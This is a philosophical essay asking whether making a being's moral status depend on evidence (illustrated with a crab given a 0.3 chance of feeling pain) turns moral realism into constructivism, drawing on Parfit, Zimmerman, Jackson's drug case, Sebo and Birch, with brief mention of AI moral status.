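# Evidence-relative moral status: does it turn moral realism into constructivism?

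## Moral status, moral realism and constructivism

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as an adult human does and a cup does not. Philosophers usually attribute this status to features of the being, such as its capacity to suffer. However, we often do not know whether animals, fetuses and machines have the relevant features, so some accounts let what we owe them depend on our evidence. A stronger view is that the evidence determines moral status itself. This idea of evidence-relative moral status belongs partly to ethics and partly to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. If a being's status depends on what we have found out about it, morality may look like something people make.

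Suppose a cook is about to drop a live crab into boiling water, and the evidence, fairly weighed, gives a 0.3 chance that the crab feels pain. That is high enough that the cook cannot ignore it, but too low to settle the question. The example requires only that the cook is uncertain, and the real evidence may support a higher figure. Live Science's *Do crabs feel pain?* describes a 2016 study in which hermit crabs left their shells to escape electric shocks, but did so less readily when they could smell a predator. A plain reflex should not vary with the smell, so the behaviour looks like a trade-off between pain and danger. The article also presents a newer study of shore crabs as strong further evidence.

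Suppose the evidence gives a 0.3 chance that a crab feels pain. On one view, the crab's moral status depends on whether it actually feels pain, and the 0.3 measures our ignorance. On another view, its status depends on the evidence, so the crab has some moral status because of the 0.3 chance, and would have less, or none, if the chance were 0.001. If a new experiment is published that raises the chance to 0.8, the second view implies that the crab's status has risen although the crab itself has not changed, while the first implies only that we have learned something about the crab.

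That result seems to be a problem for moral realism, which is roughly the view that morality is there for us to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains this kind of objectivity with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and we could all be wrong about it. But its price of $1,000 does seem to depend on us, since it would be worth more if we all thought so. If a crab's moral status rises when a paper is published, that status is more like the diamond's price than its composition. And if people create the price, perhaps they create the status too, which is close to what constructivists believe about morality in general.

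### What moral status is and where it comes from

Something has moral status if it gives others moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. A moral patient is something that has moral status. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) illustrates "for its own sake" with a wheelchair, which may matter a good deal morally because its owner cannot flourish without it, but matters only derivatively. A crab could also matter only derivatively. Kant thought that cruelty to animals might lead us to mistreat people, and a cook who spared a crab for that reason would be treating it as if it had moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* states that the crab would not thereby have moral status, since the reason for sparing it is for the sake of people.

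That entry also says that, on most non-utilitarian views, someone who acts against these reasons without justification wrongs the entity and owed it something better. Utilitarians don't need this idea, because for them moral status means having one's interests counted in the sum that determines the best action. This report uses "moral status" in the richer, non-utilitarian sense, so a cook who needlessly boils a crab with moral status wrongs the crab. The entry also describes the reasons as impartial. A parent has special reasons not to harm her own child, but the reasons that make up the child's moral status apply to every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian.

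Moral status may come in degrees. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers distinguishes full status from partial status. A being has full status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, while partial status requires only that it matter for its own sake to some extent. The cook faces a moral problem even if the crab has only partial status.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Chalmers lists two looser uses of the word, one for consciousness of any kind and one for mere responsiveness of the senses, with or without experience. Sentientism is the view that an entity has moral status if and only if it is sentient. The claim that sentience is enough for moral status has wide support. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) gives the usual reason, that pain and pleasure matter directly to the being that has them and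 make its life go worse or better. It adds that a sentient being need not have the same moral status as a typical adult human, who is also rational. The claim that sentience is necessary is more contentious. Peter Singer defended it by arguing that a being that cannot suffer or enjoy things has no interests, and so nothing for morality to protect.

Definitions of sentientism vary. *Artificial Persons* (2026) defines it as the claim that sentience suffices for moral status and is the best route for assessing whether AI systems have it. This combines a claim about what gives a being moral status (a ground) with a claim about how we should find out whether it has it (a criterion). Someone could accept either claim without the other. In the crab's case, the distinction is between what would give the crab moral status and the evidence we use to assess whether it has it.

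Chalmers rejects sentientism in the sense defined above. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", beings who consciously perceive, think and pursue projects but never have good or bad experiences such as pleasure or pain. He argues that it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. If he is right, a being can have moral status without sentience, and consciousness of any kind may be enough. An opponent can reply that a Vulcan has no real desires and so no interests. Chalmers answers that Vulcans have goals, judge them important and act on them, as beings with desires ordinarily do.

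Other rival accounts ground moral status in agency. Kant grounded it in autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ends through reason, and held that beings without autonomy have no moral status. *Artificial Persons* proposes a related ground, a set of moral powers that a being could have without being conscious or sentient. A crab would presumably lack these capacities whether or not it feels pain, so for a strict Kantian the 0.3 would not affect its moral status.

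Relational accounts differ from the others in basing moral status on social relations. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises Mark Coeckelbergh's view that moral status grows through social practices. Other relational accounts appeal to particular ties, such as being someone's child or belonging to the same community. The standing objection, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status, is that such ties give reasons only to those who have them. A Martian has no tie to a human infant, but the infant's moral status should still give him a reason not to kill it.

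On the standard view, an entity's moral status rests on its own features. Sentientists, Chalmers and Kantians disagree about which feature matters, but they would all have the cook examine the crab to find out whether it has moral status. Relational accounts place the ground of moral status partly outside the entity. If evidence were the ground, it would also lie outside the entity, because our knowledge of a crab, like our fondness for it, is not a feature of the crab.

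### Realism and its rivals

"Moral realism" names a weaker and a stronger doctrine, and much of the trouble with the crab comes from switching between them. On the weaker doctrine, moral claims purport to report facts, and some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) is organised around whether these two claims hold. Philosophers call this doctrine minimal realism, following a distinction of Gideon Rosen's. The stronger doctrine, robust realism, adds that the moral facts are objective, in the way that the diamond's being carbon is objective.

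The addition is hard to state precisely. "Independent of minds" is not quite right, because whether an act is wrong often depends on the intention behind it or the pain it causes. Many philosophers therefore speak of independence from stances. In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Cuneo defines a stance as an attitudinal state or activity, actual or counterfactual, and calls a fact stance-independent if a full metaphysical account of it can be given without mentioning any stance. Approving of something is a stance, and so is the agreement that people would reach if they were better informed. Here, "moral realism" without a qualifier means the robust view that there are moral truths and that none of the basic ones holds because anyone accepts, endorses or would choose it.

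For a realist of this kind, "the crab has moral status" states a fact. A realist who is also a sentientist will add that the sentence is true if the crab can suffer, because any being that can suffer has moral status. This is a normative principle, a general claim that links non-moral facts to moral ones, and it would hold even if everyone rejected it. Neither realism nor the principle guarantees that we can find out whether the crab can suffer. Objective facts are ones we can all be mistaken about, so a realist should accept that we might be wrong about crabs for a very long time.

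Constructivists agree with realists that there are moral truths but disagree about what makes them true. They hold that moral truths follow from agents' practical standpoint or from a suitable procedure of agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes the view as holding that any normative truths are not fixed by normative facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* illustrates the contrast with a modern version of Plato's question about piety and the gods, which asks whether we take certain actions to be wrong because they are wrong, or whether they are wrong because we take them to be so. Realists give the first answer and constructivists the second.

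Most constructivists who give the second answer idealise the "taking" that counts, so they don't make morality simply a matter of opinion. They might say, for instance, that "the crab has moral status" is true if agents who reasoned properly under fair conditions would settle on principles that protect crabs for their own sake. Real cooks may fall well short of those conditions, so a constructivist, like a realist, can hold that all of them are wrong about the crab. But a constructivist cannot allow that the ideal agents, having reasoned without fault, might still have missed some further moral fact about crabs.

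Constructivists therefore count as minimal realists, but philosophers dispute whether they are realists without the qualifier. Some self-described realists see certain forms of constructivism as serious ways to defend realism. Others, including Derek Parfit and David Enoch, think that making moral facts fundamentally dependent on us changes the subject. The definition of realism above excludes constructivism, as the second group would, because otherwise the question of whether realism turns into constructivism would have no content.

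Expressivists hold that moral judgements fundamentally express attitudes rather than describe things. In A. J. Ayer's early version, calling stealing money wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval. An expressivist would take "the crab has moral status" to express an attitude, perhaps a readiness to treat the crab's pain as a reason not to boil it.

Later expressivists have tried to keep more of ordinary moral talk, including the thought that the crab would matter even if nobody cared. As the philosopher Veluwenkamp explains, Simon Blackburn, who calls his position quasi-realism, treats a claim such as "if people felt fine about kicking dogs, it would be fine" as itself a moral claim. To assert it would be to approve of letting people's sentiments settle how one feels about kicking dogs, which anyone who finds the kicking repugnant will also find repugnant.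 Blackburn can also call his verdict true, if "it is true that kicking dogs is wrong" only repeats that kicking dogs is wrong. Expressivism then becomes hard to distinguish from minimal realism.

Error theorists agree with realists that people who say "the crab has moral status" are trying to state a fact, but think they always fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism compares this to the atheist's view of "God loves you", where the speaker means to state a truth but the world does not contain what would make it true. On this view, "the crab has moral status" is untrue, and so are "the cook has moral status" and the claim that the cook has a moral right to boil the crab.

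### Constructivism about everything and about one thing

A global constructivist explains every normative truth, including every truth about what anyone has reason to do, in terms of the practical standpoint, while a local constructivist explains only one domain. The best-known local example is John Rawls's theory of justice, in which the principles of justice are those that free and equal citizens would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own place in society. Another is T. M. Scanlon's theory of right and wrong, in which an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it.

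Local constructivism is compatible with realism elsewhere. Scanlon's test relies on people having reasons to reject principles, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he appears to favour a kind of realism about those more basic reasons. A philosopher could likewise be a constructivist about moral status alone. She might think that agents settle by a fair procedure which beings to protect for their own sake, but that the wrongness of cruelty, or the reasons that go into the procedure, do not depend on anyone's stance. An argument that establishes constructivism about the crab's moral status would therefore not by itself establish constructivism about morality as a whole.

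### The inference from evidence to constructivism

The worry about the crab can now take the form of an argument.

1. Whether the crab has moral status depends on the evidence about whether it feels pain.
2. Evidence depends on minds.
3. So whether the crab has moral status depends on minds.
4. If moral status depends on minds, realism about moral status is false.
5. If realism about moral status is false for that reason, constructivism about moral status is true.
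6. So realism about moral status is false, and constructivism about it is true.

Each premise has some plausibility. The first resembles what a conscientious cook already does, since she has only the evidence to go on. One can support the second by pointing out that evidence is somebody's evidence. The hermit crabs would have left their shells even if nobody had observed them, but it took observers to treat their behaviour as a sign of pain. The fourth seems to restate the definition of objectivity, with the diamond's price as the model. The fifth seems the least plausible at first, since one can reject robust realism without being a constructivist, as expressivists, error theorists and subjectivists who have no use for an idealised procedure do. Its appeal comes from the words "for that reason". If there are truths about moral status and minds make them true, constructivism seems the natural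 name for the result.

The next three sections cover premise 1. The first separates duties that depend on the facts from duties that depend on evidence or belief, since a cook's duties may vary with her evidence even if the crab's status does not. The second covers what existing accounts of animals, fetuses and machines make relative to evidence, and the third covers whether status itself could be relative to it. Premises 2 and 4 both use the phrase "depends on minds", and the section on mind-dependence examines whether the phrase keeps one meaning throughout, as the steps to 3 and then to 6 require. The section on where constructivism does enter covers premise 5.

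## Duties that depend on facts, evidence or belief

A cook who boils a crab alive may do wrong in more than one way. She may cause pain that nobody could have foreseen. She may have read good evidence that crabs feel pain and ignored it. Or she may believe she is torturing the crab and carry on, though it in fact feels nothing. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit distinguished a sense of "wrong" for each case.

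### Parfit's senses of "wrong"

Parfit bases his definitions on an "ordinary" sense of "wrong", which he says little about. An essay on his view in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests reading it as "mustn't be done". The definitions are then roughly as follows.

- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if someone who knew every morally relevant fact would do wrong, in the ordinary sense, by performing it.
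- An act is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense in a world that matched what the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe.
- An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense in a world that matched the agent's own beliefs about the facts.

*Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) discusses Parfit's examples of a doctor and a patient. Suppose a doctor has every reason to think that a treatment will save the patient, but it kills her. He acts wrongly only in the fact-relative sense. In a second case, the evidence shows that the treatment is almost certain to kill the patient, but the doctor foolishly believes that it will save her, and by luck it does. He acts wrongly only in the evidence-relative sense. In a third case, a doctor wants the patient dead and gives her what he believes, against the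 evidence, to be poison, but it cures her. He acts wrongly only in the belief-relative sense. Parfit ties blame to this last sense. The failed poisoner is as much to blame as a successful one, because they differ only in luck.

Parfit thinks we need all of these senses. He argues that with fewer, we would miss some important truths, and people might quarrel over a case without really disagreeing.

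He later adds a fourth sense. An act is wrong in the moral-belief-relative sense if the agent believes it to be wrong in the ordinary sense. The other definitions vary what the agent knows about the world and hold the moral principles fixed, while this one depends on the agent's own moral views. Suppose a cook boils live crabs, certain that they feel pain but believing that their pain doesn't matter. If their pain does matter, she acts wrongly in the belief-relative sense, because her act would be cruel if her factual beliefs were true. But she doesn't act wrongly in the moral-belief-relative sense, because she sees nothing wrong in what she does. Acting against one's conscience may be a fault even when the act is otherwise harmless, but an act isn't right just because the agent believes it is.

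The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine also considers a simpler scheme, in which "wrong" has a single sense and is followed by a clause that varies. We could ask whether an act would be wrong given all the facts, given only what the agent believes, or given only her evidence. The problem with "given only" is that a promise may bind someone who made it freely but not someone who made it under threat, so the question of what a person ought to do given only that she promised has no answer.

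Parfit's definitions run into difficulty when the evidence supports only a probability. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity*, shows this with one of Parfit's examples. Floodwater threatens 100 miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flooding one shaft has a 50 per cent chance of saving everyone and otherwise kills everyone, while flooding both is certain to save 90. On the evidence, the rescuers clearly ought to flood both. But their beliefs about the odds are already true, and anyone who knew all the facts would flood only the empty shaft. Asking what they ought to do if their beliefs were true therefore gives the wrong answer.

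Both difficulties ease if the evidence assigns a probability to each possibility and the agent weighs each option's outcomes across all of them. The possibility that a promise was free then gets one probability and the possibility that it was forced gets another, so no relevant fact is left out. Parfit moves toward this approach with a view he calls "expectabilism", on which the right act is the one with the best expected outcome. The cook must also weigh possible outcomes by their probability, because her evidence gives her only the 0.3 probability.

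### Jackson's drug case

Much of the debate about evidence and duty concerns a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will relieve it without completely curing it. Of two other drugs, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Suppose that the partial relief is certain and worth 80, that the complete cure is worth 100, and that the patient's death is worth −1000. The safe drug has an expected value of 80. Each of the others has an expected value of

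0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450.

Jill should clearly give the safe drug. Gambling on one of the other two would be better only if she were more than 98 per cent sure that it was the cure. Yet she also knows that the safe drug is not the best option, because one of the other two would do more for the patient, but she doesn't know which.

Spelman's *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (2017) distinguishes three views of what fixes our duties. Objectivists hold that duties depend on the facts, whatever the agent believes or has evidence for. Prospectivists hold that they depend on the agent's evidence, and subjectivists that they depend on her beliefs. Objectivism in this sense differs from moral realism, and a realist can hold any of the three views. According to Spelman, philosophers have traditionally stated consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics in objectivist form. A traditional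 consequentialist, for example, holds that we must do what is best, not what seems best.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Michael Zimmerman, the leading prospectivist, starts from the idea that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. If Jill is conscientious, she will give the safe drug. But objectivism implies that giving it is wrong, and Jill is in a position to know this, because she knows a better drug is on the shelf. So if objectivism were true, a conscientious person would knowingly do wrong. Zimmerman concludes that objectivism is false and that Jill's duty is to give the safe drug.

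Simpler cases of ignorance do not have this result. A review of Zimmerman's later book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a doctor who can either prescribe penicillin or do nothing for a patient with an annoying but non-fatal condition. For all the doctor knows, the penicillin might cure the patient or poison him. If he withholds it when it would have been a cure, objectivists must say that he failed in his duty, which sounds harsh, but he did not knowingly do wrong. Objectivists have long dealt with such cases by separating wrongdoing from blame. G. E. Moore said that a driver who speeds out of a side road may be to blame even if the main road happens to be empty and he has done nothing wrong. This separation helps less with Jill, who intentionally does what she knows is second best.

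On Zimmerman's view, Jill ought to choose the option with the best prospects. To a first approximation, this is the option with the highest projected value:

PV(A) = Σ pr(Oᵢ | A) × V(Oᵢ),

where the Oᵢ are the possible outcomes of act A, pr is the probability that the agent's evidence supports, and V is the value of each outcome. This does not mean choosing the option most likely to be best. The safe drug has no chance at all of being best, and it still has the best prospects.

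The formula also has to include evidence about values. The review describes a doctor who can relieve a patient's condition with a harmless drug, or cure it completely with either of two others. Preparing one of these means killing a dog, and preparing the other means wiping out the last members of a species of lichen. A trusted adviser tells her that one of the two sacrifices matters immensely, but won't say which. She knows all the ordinary facts and still ought to use the harmless drug, so V has to be an average over what the outcome might be worth. Similarly, a cook could be unsure both whether a crab feels pain and how much that pain matters.

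Subjectivists go further and hold that an agent's beliefs determine her duty, even if she has poor grounds for them. Zimmerman objects that any act, however vile, could then be right because the agent thought it best. Spelman, a subjectivist, accepts that it was permissible for Hitler to command genocide if he believed it was for the best. Spelman argues that this is not a good reason to reject subjectivism, though most people will think it is an excellent one.

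### What objectivists reply

Objectivists can agree that Jill should not gamble. Graham gives a qualified defence of objectivism in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. According to *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), he holds that a conscientious person will do something slightly wrong to avoid risking a much graver wrong. So Jill can knowingly do wrong and still be conscientious.

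Suppose the gravity of a wrong is the amount by which an act falls short of the best option. Giving the safe drug is then a wrong of 20, since it yields 80 when 100 was possible. Each of the other drugs has a 0.5 chance of being no wrong and a 0.5 chance of being a wrong of 1100, for an average of 550. Jill should therefore give the safe drug. Choosing the option with the smallest expected wrong always agrees with maximizing expected value, because the best possible outcome is worth the same on average whichever option she takes, and an option's expected wrong is that fixed amount minus the option's own expected value.

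Graham also denies that objectivism leaves people without guidance when they are uncertain. He gives the example of a selfish person who comes to believe that pleasure is all that makes a life go well. This hedonism makes well-being depend on the facts about pleasure and pain, not on anyone's evidence, but the selfish person can still combine it with a sensible theory of decision to choose what to do. A conscientious person could do the same with an objectivist theory of right and wrong.

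Graham and Zimmerman therefore give Jill the same advice and disagree only about whether she does wrong in following it. Graham says she does, but as the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, it would be odd for Jill to hand over a harmless drug while thinking "I know this is wrong, but…".

*What's at Stake* raises a deeper objection, that avoiding wrongdoing is the wrong thing to care about. Suppose someone will soon be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and expects that she will wrongly help only a little. If bad luck then takes away the first two options, she will blamelessly do nothing and so avoid a wrong. No decent person would welcome this. She cares about the help, and whether she acted rightly matters to her mainly because of it.

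Objectivists also appeal to advice and hindsight. Suppose a pharmacist knows which drug is the cure. If Jill asks him what she ought to do, he will name that drug, although nothing in her evidence favours it. He seems to be telling her about a duty she already had. Similarly, if Jill later learns which drug was the cure, she may say "I should have given that one", which suggests that she had this duty all along.

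Prospectivists have several answers. *What's at Stake* points out that advisers who know only a little more than we do also tell us what we "ought" to do. If the pharmacist has a test that makes him 99 per cent sure of one drug, its expected value for him is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1000 = 89, which is more than 80, so he will tell Jill that she ought to give it. But he doesn't know that it is the cure, and it may kill the patient. His "ought" therefore reflects better evidence, not the facts. Spelman observes that, in hindsight, Jill might well say that she should have given the other drug, but not that she had violated a moral obligation. "Should" can express a wish that things had gone differently, so it is weak evidence about duty.

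Zimmerman can also say that the pharmacist's advice changes Jill's evidence and so changes her duty. According to the review, this makes almost any advice true. If the pharmacist maliciously names the lethal drug and Jill has good reason to trust him, her evidence favours that drug and giving it becomes her duty. Yet surely he told her something false. A prospectivist could reply that the pharmacist's statement is false relative to his own evidence. But then "ought" means something different when he says it than when she does, which Zimmerman wants to avoid.

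He wants to avoid it because Jill is asking which drug to give her patient. In a variant of the case, one drug would in fact be best, Jill believes that a second would be, and her evidence favours a third. Telling her that she ought objectively to give the first, subjectively the second and prospectively the third does not help her decide. Graham agrees with Zimmerman that the conscientious person is asking a single question, though he gives it the opposite answer. Parfit's many senses of "ought" seem evasive to both of them.

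The reviewer thinks there are two questions after all, because conscientious people also inquire. Jill would look up the drugs if she could, and the natural explanation is that she wants to find out what her duty is. On Zimmerman's view, looking them up would give her a new duty rather than reveal the one she already had. This seems a fair point against the claim that only evidence-relative duty matters to her. But Jill has a simpler reason to look up the drugs, since the patient would do better. Complete information would let her secure 100 instead of 80, a gain of 20 whether or not she already had some unknown duty.

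*What's at Stake* suggests that objectivists and prospectivists have little left to dispute. A conscientious person ultimately cares about how things actually turn out, as objectivists stress, and she should decide by what her evidence supports, as prospectivists stress. This is all the cook needs, though it may be too quick as a verdict on which acts are wrong.

### The cook's arithmetic

Suppose boiling the crab alive does 100 units of harm if it feels pain and none if it doesn't. Stunning it first prevents any pain, but the time and trouble count as 5 units of harm. As before, the evidence gives a 0.3 chance that the crab feels pain. If the cook doesn't stun the crab, the expected harm is 0.3 × 100 = 30. Since 30 is more than 5, she ought, in the evidence-relative sense, to stun it.

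In the fact-relative sense, the cook ought to stun the crab only if it actually feels pain. If it does, stunning it prevents a harm of 100 for a burden of 5, and otherwise she bears that burden for no benefit. In the belief-relative sense, her duty depends on what she believes, so a cook who is convinced that crabs feel no pain has no duty to stun them, however bad her reasons.

The evidence-relative duty begins once the chance of pain exceeds 0.05. At a chance of 0.001, the expected harm is 0.1, so the cook has no such duty. The philosopher Jeff Sebo's expected value principle, which the next section covers, uses the same kind of multiplication.

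So far the cook is like the doctor with the penicillin. She doesn't know whether stunning is the best option, so an objectivist need not say that she knowingly does wrong. A third option would put her in Jill's position. Suppose she could chill the crab before boiling it, at a loss of 1, and that this would reduce the harm from 100 to 8 if the crab feels pain. Chilling is certainly not the best option. If the crab feels pain, stunning is better (a total loss of 5 against 9), and if it doesn't, boiling it at once is better (0 against 1). But the expected loss from chilling is 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4, which is less than the 5 for stunning or the 30 for boiling at once. On her evidence, she ought to chill the crab, though she knows that another option would be better.

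### Whose evidence counts

The 0.3 probability of pain must be relative to someone's evidence. That could be the cook's, her community's, or that of an ideal inquirer who has run every relevant experiment. Suppose the cook's only evidence is an old textbook that she has good reason to trust, and it puts the chance of pain at 0.005. Her community's evidence, the published research, puts it at 0.3, and the ideal inquirer's evidence would put it at 0.9. The expected losses for the three options are then as follows.

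| Whose evidence | Chance of pain | Boil at once | Chill first | Stun first | What the cook ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cook's | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 5 | Boil at once |
| The community's | 0.3 | 30 | 3.4 | 5 | Chill first |
| The ideal inquirer's | 0.9 | 90 | 8.2 | 5 | Stun first |

The crab, the cook and the kitchen are the same in every row, but the cook's duty is different for each body of evidence. The claim "her duty depends on the evidence" is therefore incomplete unless we specify whose evidence.

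In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman (2007) says that duty depends on the evidence available to the agent, so that someone with better evidence in the same situation would have a different duty. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Living with Uncertainty* quotes his admission that he has "little to say" to clarify the idea of available evidence, and calls this a serious drawback. A study may be on the cook's shelf, in a library across town, or behind a paywall in a language she can't read, and it is unclear which of these would make it available to her.

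Even evidence that an agent already has causes problems. The philosopher Holly Smith imagines a doctor, Harry, who must choose among three options, all of which might cure his patient. The first could cost the patient a foot, the second his left hand and the third his right hand, which would be worst. Harry's evidence determines how probable each result is, but he has no time to work out the probabilities. A reliable colleague tells him only that the first option does not have the highest projected value given those probabilities. If Harry were conscientious, he would still choose the first option, because its worst result is the least bad and he can't tell which of the other two is better. Zimmerman responded by counting only the justified degrees of belief that the agent has actually formed. On this view, a cook who owns the research but has never thought about what it implies may have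 no duty to stun the crab.

That seems to reward not thinking. Zimmerman answers that people can also have duties to improve their evidence. In the case with only two options, a cook who thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a crab feels pain, and so stuns every crab, loses 5 per crab. If she could test perfectly for pain, she would expect to stun only 0.3 of them, for an average loss of 1.5, so the test is worth up to 3.5 per crab. But the same reasoning gives the cook with the textbook little reason to test. She expects to lose only 0.5 per crab by boiling it at once, so on her own evidence even a perfect test is worth less than that.

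Making duties depend on the community's evidence would solve the problem of the complacent cook, but cooks who have no way of learning what the community knows would also have duties based on it. An ideal inquirer's evidence would include even more that cooks may be unable to learn. If such an inquirer always reached certainty, the cook's duty would be what objectivists say it is. But the inquirer might never be certain about crabs, since every possible observation of a crab's behaviour and nerves could leave some doubt about whether it feels anything.

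### The duty and the crab

If duties depend on evidence, rights may too. Zimmerman accepts the common view that one person has a right against another exactly when the other owes her a duty. Suppose you lend someone a book and he promises to return it by Friday. All his evidence favours one delivery service, which will in fact lose the parcel. On Zimmerman's view, he ought to use that service, and that is all you have a right to. Your right therefore depends on his evidence, but your interest in getting the book back does not, because losing it leaves you worse off however careful he was.

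A crab that feels pain has an interest in not being boiled alive, whatever evidence the cook has. A new study might give the cook a duty to stun the crab, or even give the crab a right to be stunned if crabs have rights, but it would do so by changing what the cook ought to do about an interest the crab already had.

The difference is clearest if the crab feels nothing. Zimmerman thinks that a doctor who gambles recklessly with a patient's health wrongs the patient even when the gamble pays off. But if sentientism is true, a cook who boils an unfeeling crab without precautions, when the evidence gives a 0.3 chance of pain, acts wrongly in the evidence-relative sense but wrongs nobody, because the crab has no moral status. She can therefore know that she ought to stun the crab without knowing whether she owes this to the crab. The evidence can settle what she ought to do even if the crab's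 moral status depends entirely on whether it can suffer, so someone who thinks that moral status itself depends on evidence would need a further argument.

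## What current accounts make relative to evidence

Philosophers have proposed several ways of deciding how to treat crabs, insects, human fetuses, AI systems and other beings whose sentience is uncertain. Almost all of their proposals mention evidence or probability, so they can look like support for premise 1, the claim that a being's moral status depends on the evidence about it. But evidence could matter to a proposal in any of four places:

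- the ground of moral status, if only features that people can detect could give a being that status;
- the criterion, if the test we use depends on what we can observe;
- our duties, if what we ought to do varies with what we know;
- moral status itself, if whether a being has it varies with the evidence about that being.

Only a proposal of the last kind would support premise 1. Even if the grounds of moral status had to be detectable, a crab's status would still depend on its own features, whether or not anyone had looked for them.

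### Sebo's three principles

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), Jeff Sebo compares three principles for treating beings that may or may not be sentient.

- The incautionary principle permits us to treat them as non-sentient.
- The precautionary principle requires us to treat them as sentient.
- The expected value principle requires us to multiply our probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were.

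The expected value principle therefore gives a being the following weight:

weight = pr(sentient) × value if sentient.

Suppose a crab that can suffer has a tenth of the moral value of a human. If there is a 0.3 chance that it can suffer, the expected value approach gives it a weight of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The precautionary principle gives it the full 0.1, and the incautionary principle allows a weight of zero. If the chance were 0.001, the precautionary weight would still be 0.1, but the expected value weight would fall to 0.0001.

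Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one. He argues that under either of them, we ought to treat many beings as having at least partial moral status, which makes morality more demanding than we might have thought and leaves us clueless more often.

In its fuller form, the principle requires us to treat the product as "the amount of moral value that they actually have". The word "treat" makes this a principle about how to act, so 0.03 is the weight that the cook should give the crab, not necessarily the crab's moral value. Without that word, the principle would make the crab's value depend on a probability. Similarly, a court must treat a defendant as innocent until someone proves his guilt, even though he may have committed the crime.

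The formula also supports the practical reading. It multiplies the probability that the crab is sentient by the value it would have if it were, and that value doesn't depend on anyone's evidence. If sentientism is true, the crab's actual value is either 0.1 or 0, depending on whether it can suffer. It is never 0.03, which is only the expected value. And since the probability is "our subjective probability", two cooks with different opinions would get different products for the same crab. The crab can hardly have two moral values at once, but the products can differ if they are the weights each cook should use.

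The difference also shows up in large groups. Suppose a restaurant boils a thousand crabs, all alike, and compare them with a thousand other creatures that are each certainly worth 0.03. Both groups have a total weight of 30. But the other creatures are certainly worth 30 in total, while the crabs have a 0.3 chance of being worth 100 and a 0.7 chance of being worth nothing. We could learn which from research on pain, whereas if each crab's value really were 0.03, we would already know what the crabs were worth.

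### A chance of mattering

Sebo and Long use a threshold instead of a product. Their normative premise is that humans have a duty to extend moral consideration to beings that have a non-negligible chance, given the evidence, of being conscious. Their descriptive premise is that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. They conclude that humans have a duty to extend moral consideration to some AI systems by then. This conclusion could be true even if no AI system is conscious in 2030, because the duty depends on the chance of consciousness given the evidence.

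Sebo told 80,000 Hours that the right question about AI systems is whether there is a "reasonable, non-negligible chance that they matter", not whether they definitely or even probably matter. This question would make little sense if having such a chance were enough to matter, because any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering would then certainly matter.

Talk of mistakes rests on the same assumption. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* distinguishes false positives, in which we treat something as a moral patient when it isn't one, from false negatives, in which we fail to recognise a moral patient. A cook who carefully weighs excellent evidence and concludes that crabs feel nothing may still be wrong about whether they matter. If our evidence fixed moral status, nobody who followed it could make either mistake.

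Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) is more cautious in tone than the expected value principle, with a chapter titled "If you might matter, we should assume you do". In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) doubt that anyone could follow this advice literally. A one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will happen. We also can't assume that every possible harm will happen, since the same victim can't die now and be in pain later. They note that the book is officially neutral between assuming that a harm will happen and multiplying the harm by its probability.

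Multiplying can also give insects far more total weight than humans. If each of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects has a 10 per cent chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, their expected total is 10¹⁹ × 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹², or a trillion human equivalents, compared with about eight billion humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use such figures to show that a panel with seats in proportion to expected sentience would have about a hundred representatives of insects for every human one. They don't say whether we should accept this result or reject the principles that lead to it. The problem is about whose interests should come first, and it would be just as hard if each insect's moral status depended entirely on whether it can suffer.

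### Birch's sentience candidates

Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) explicitly defines a "sentience candidate" in terms of evidence. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report the definition, a system qualifies if there is an evidence base that meets two conditions. The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in policy decisions affecting the system. It must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

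Birch's candidates include all adult vertebrates and insects, octopuses, crabs, human fetuses from the second trimester, and AI systems with certain computational markers of sentience. Spiders, insect larvae and nematode worms are only "investigation priorities", because the evidence about them is insufficient.

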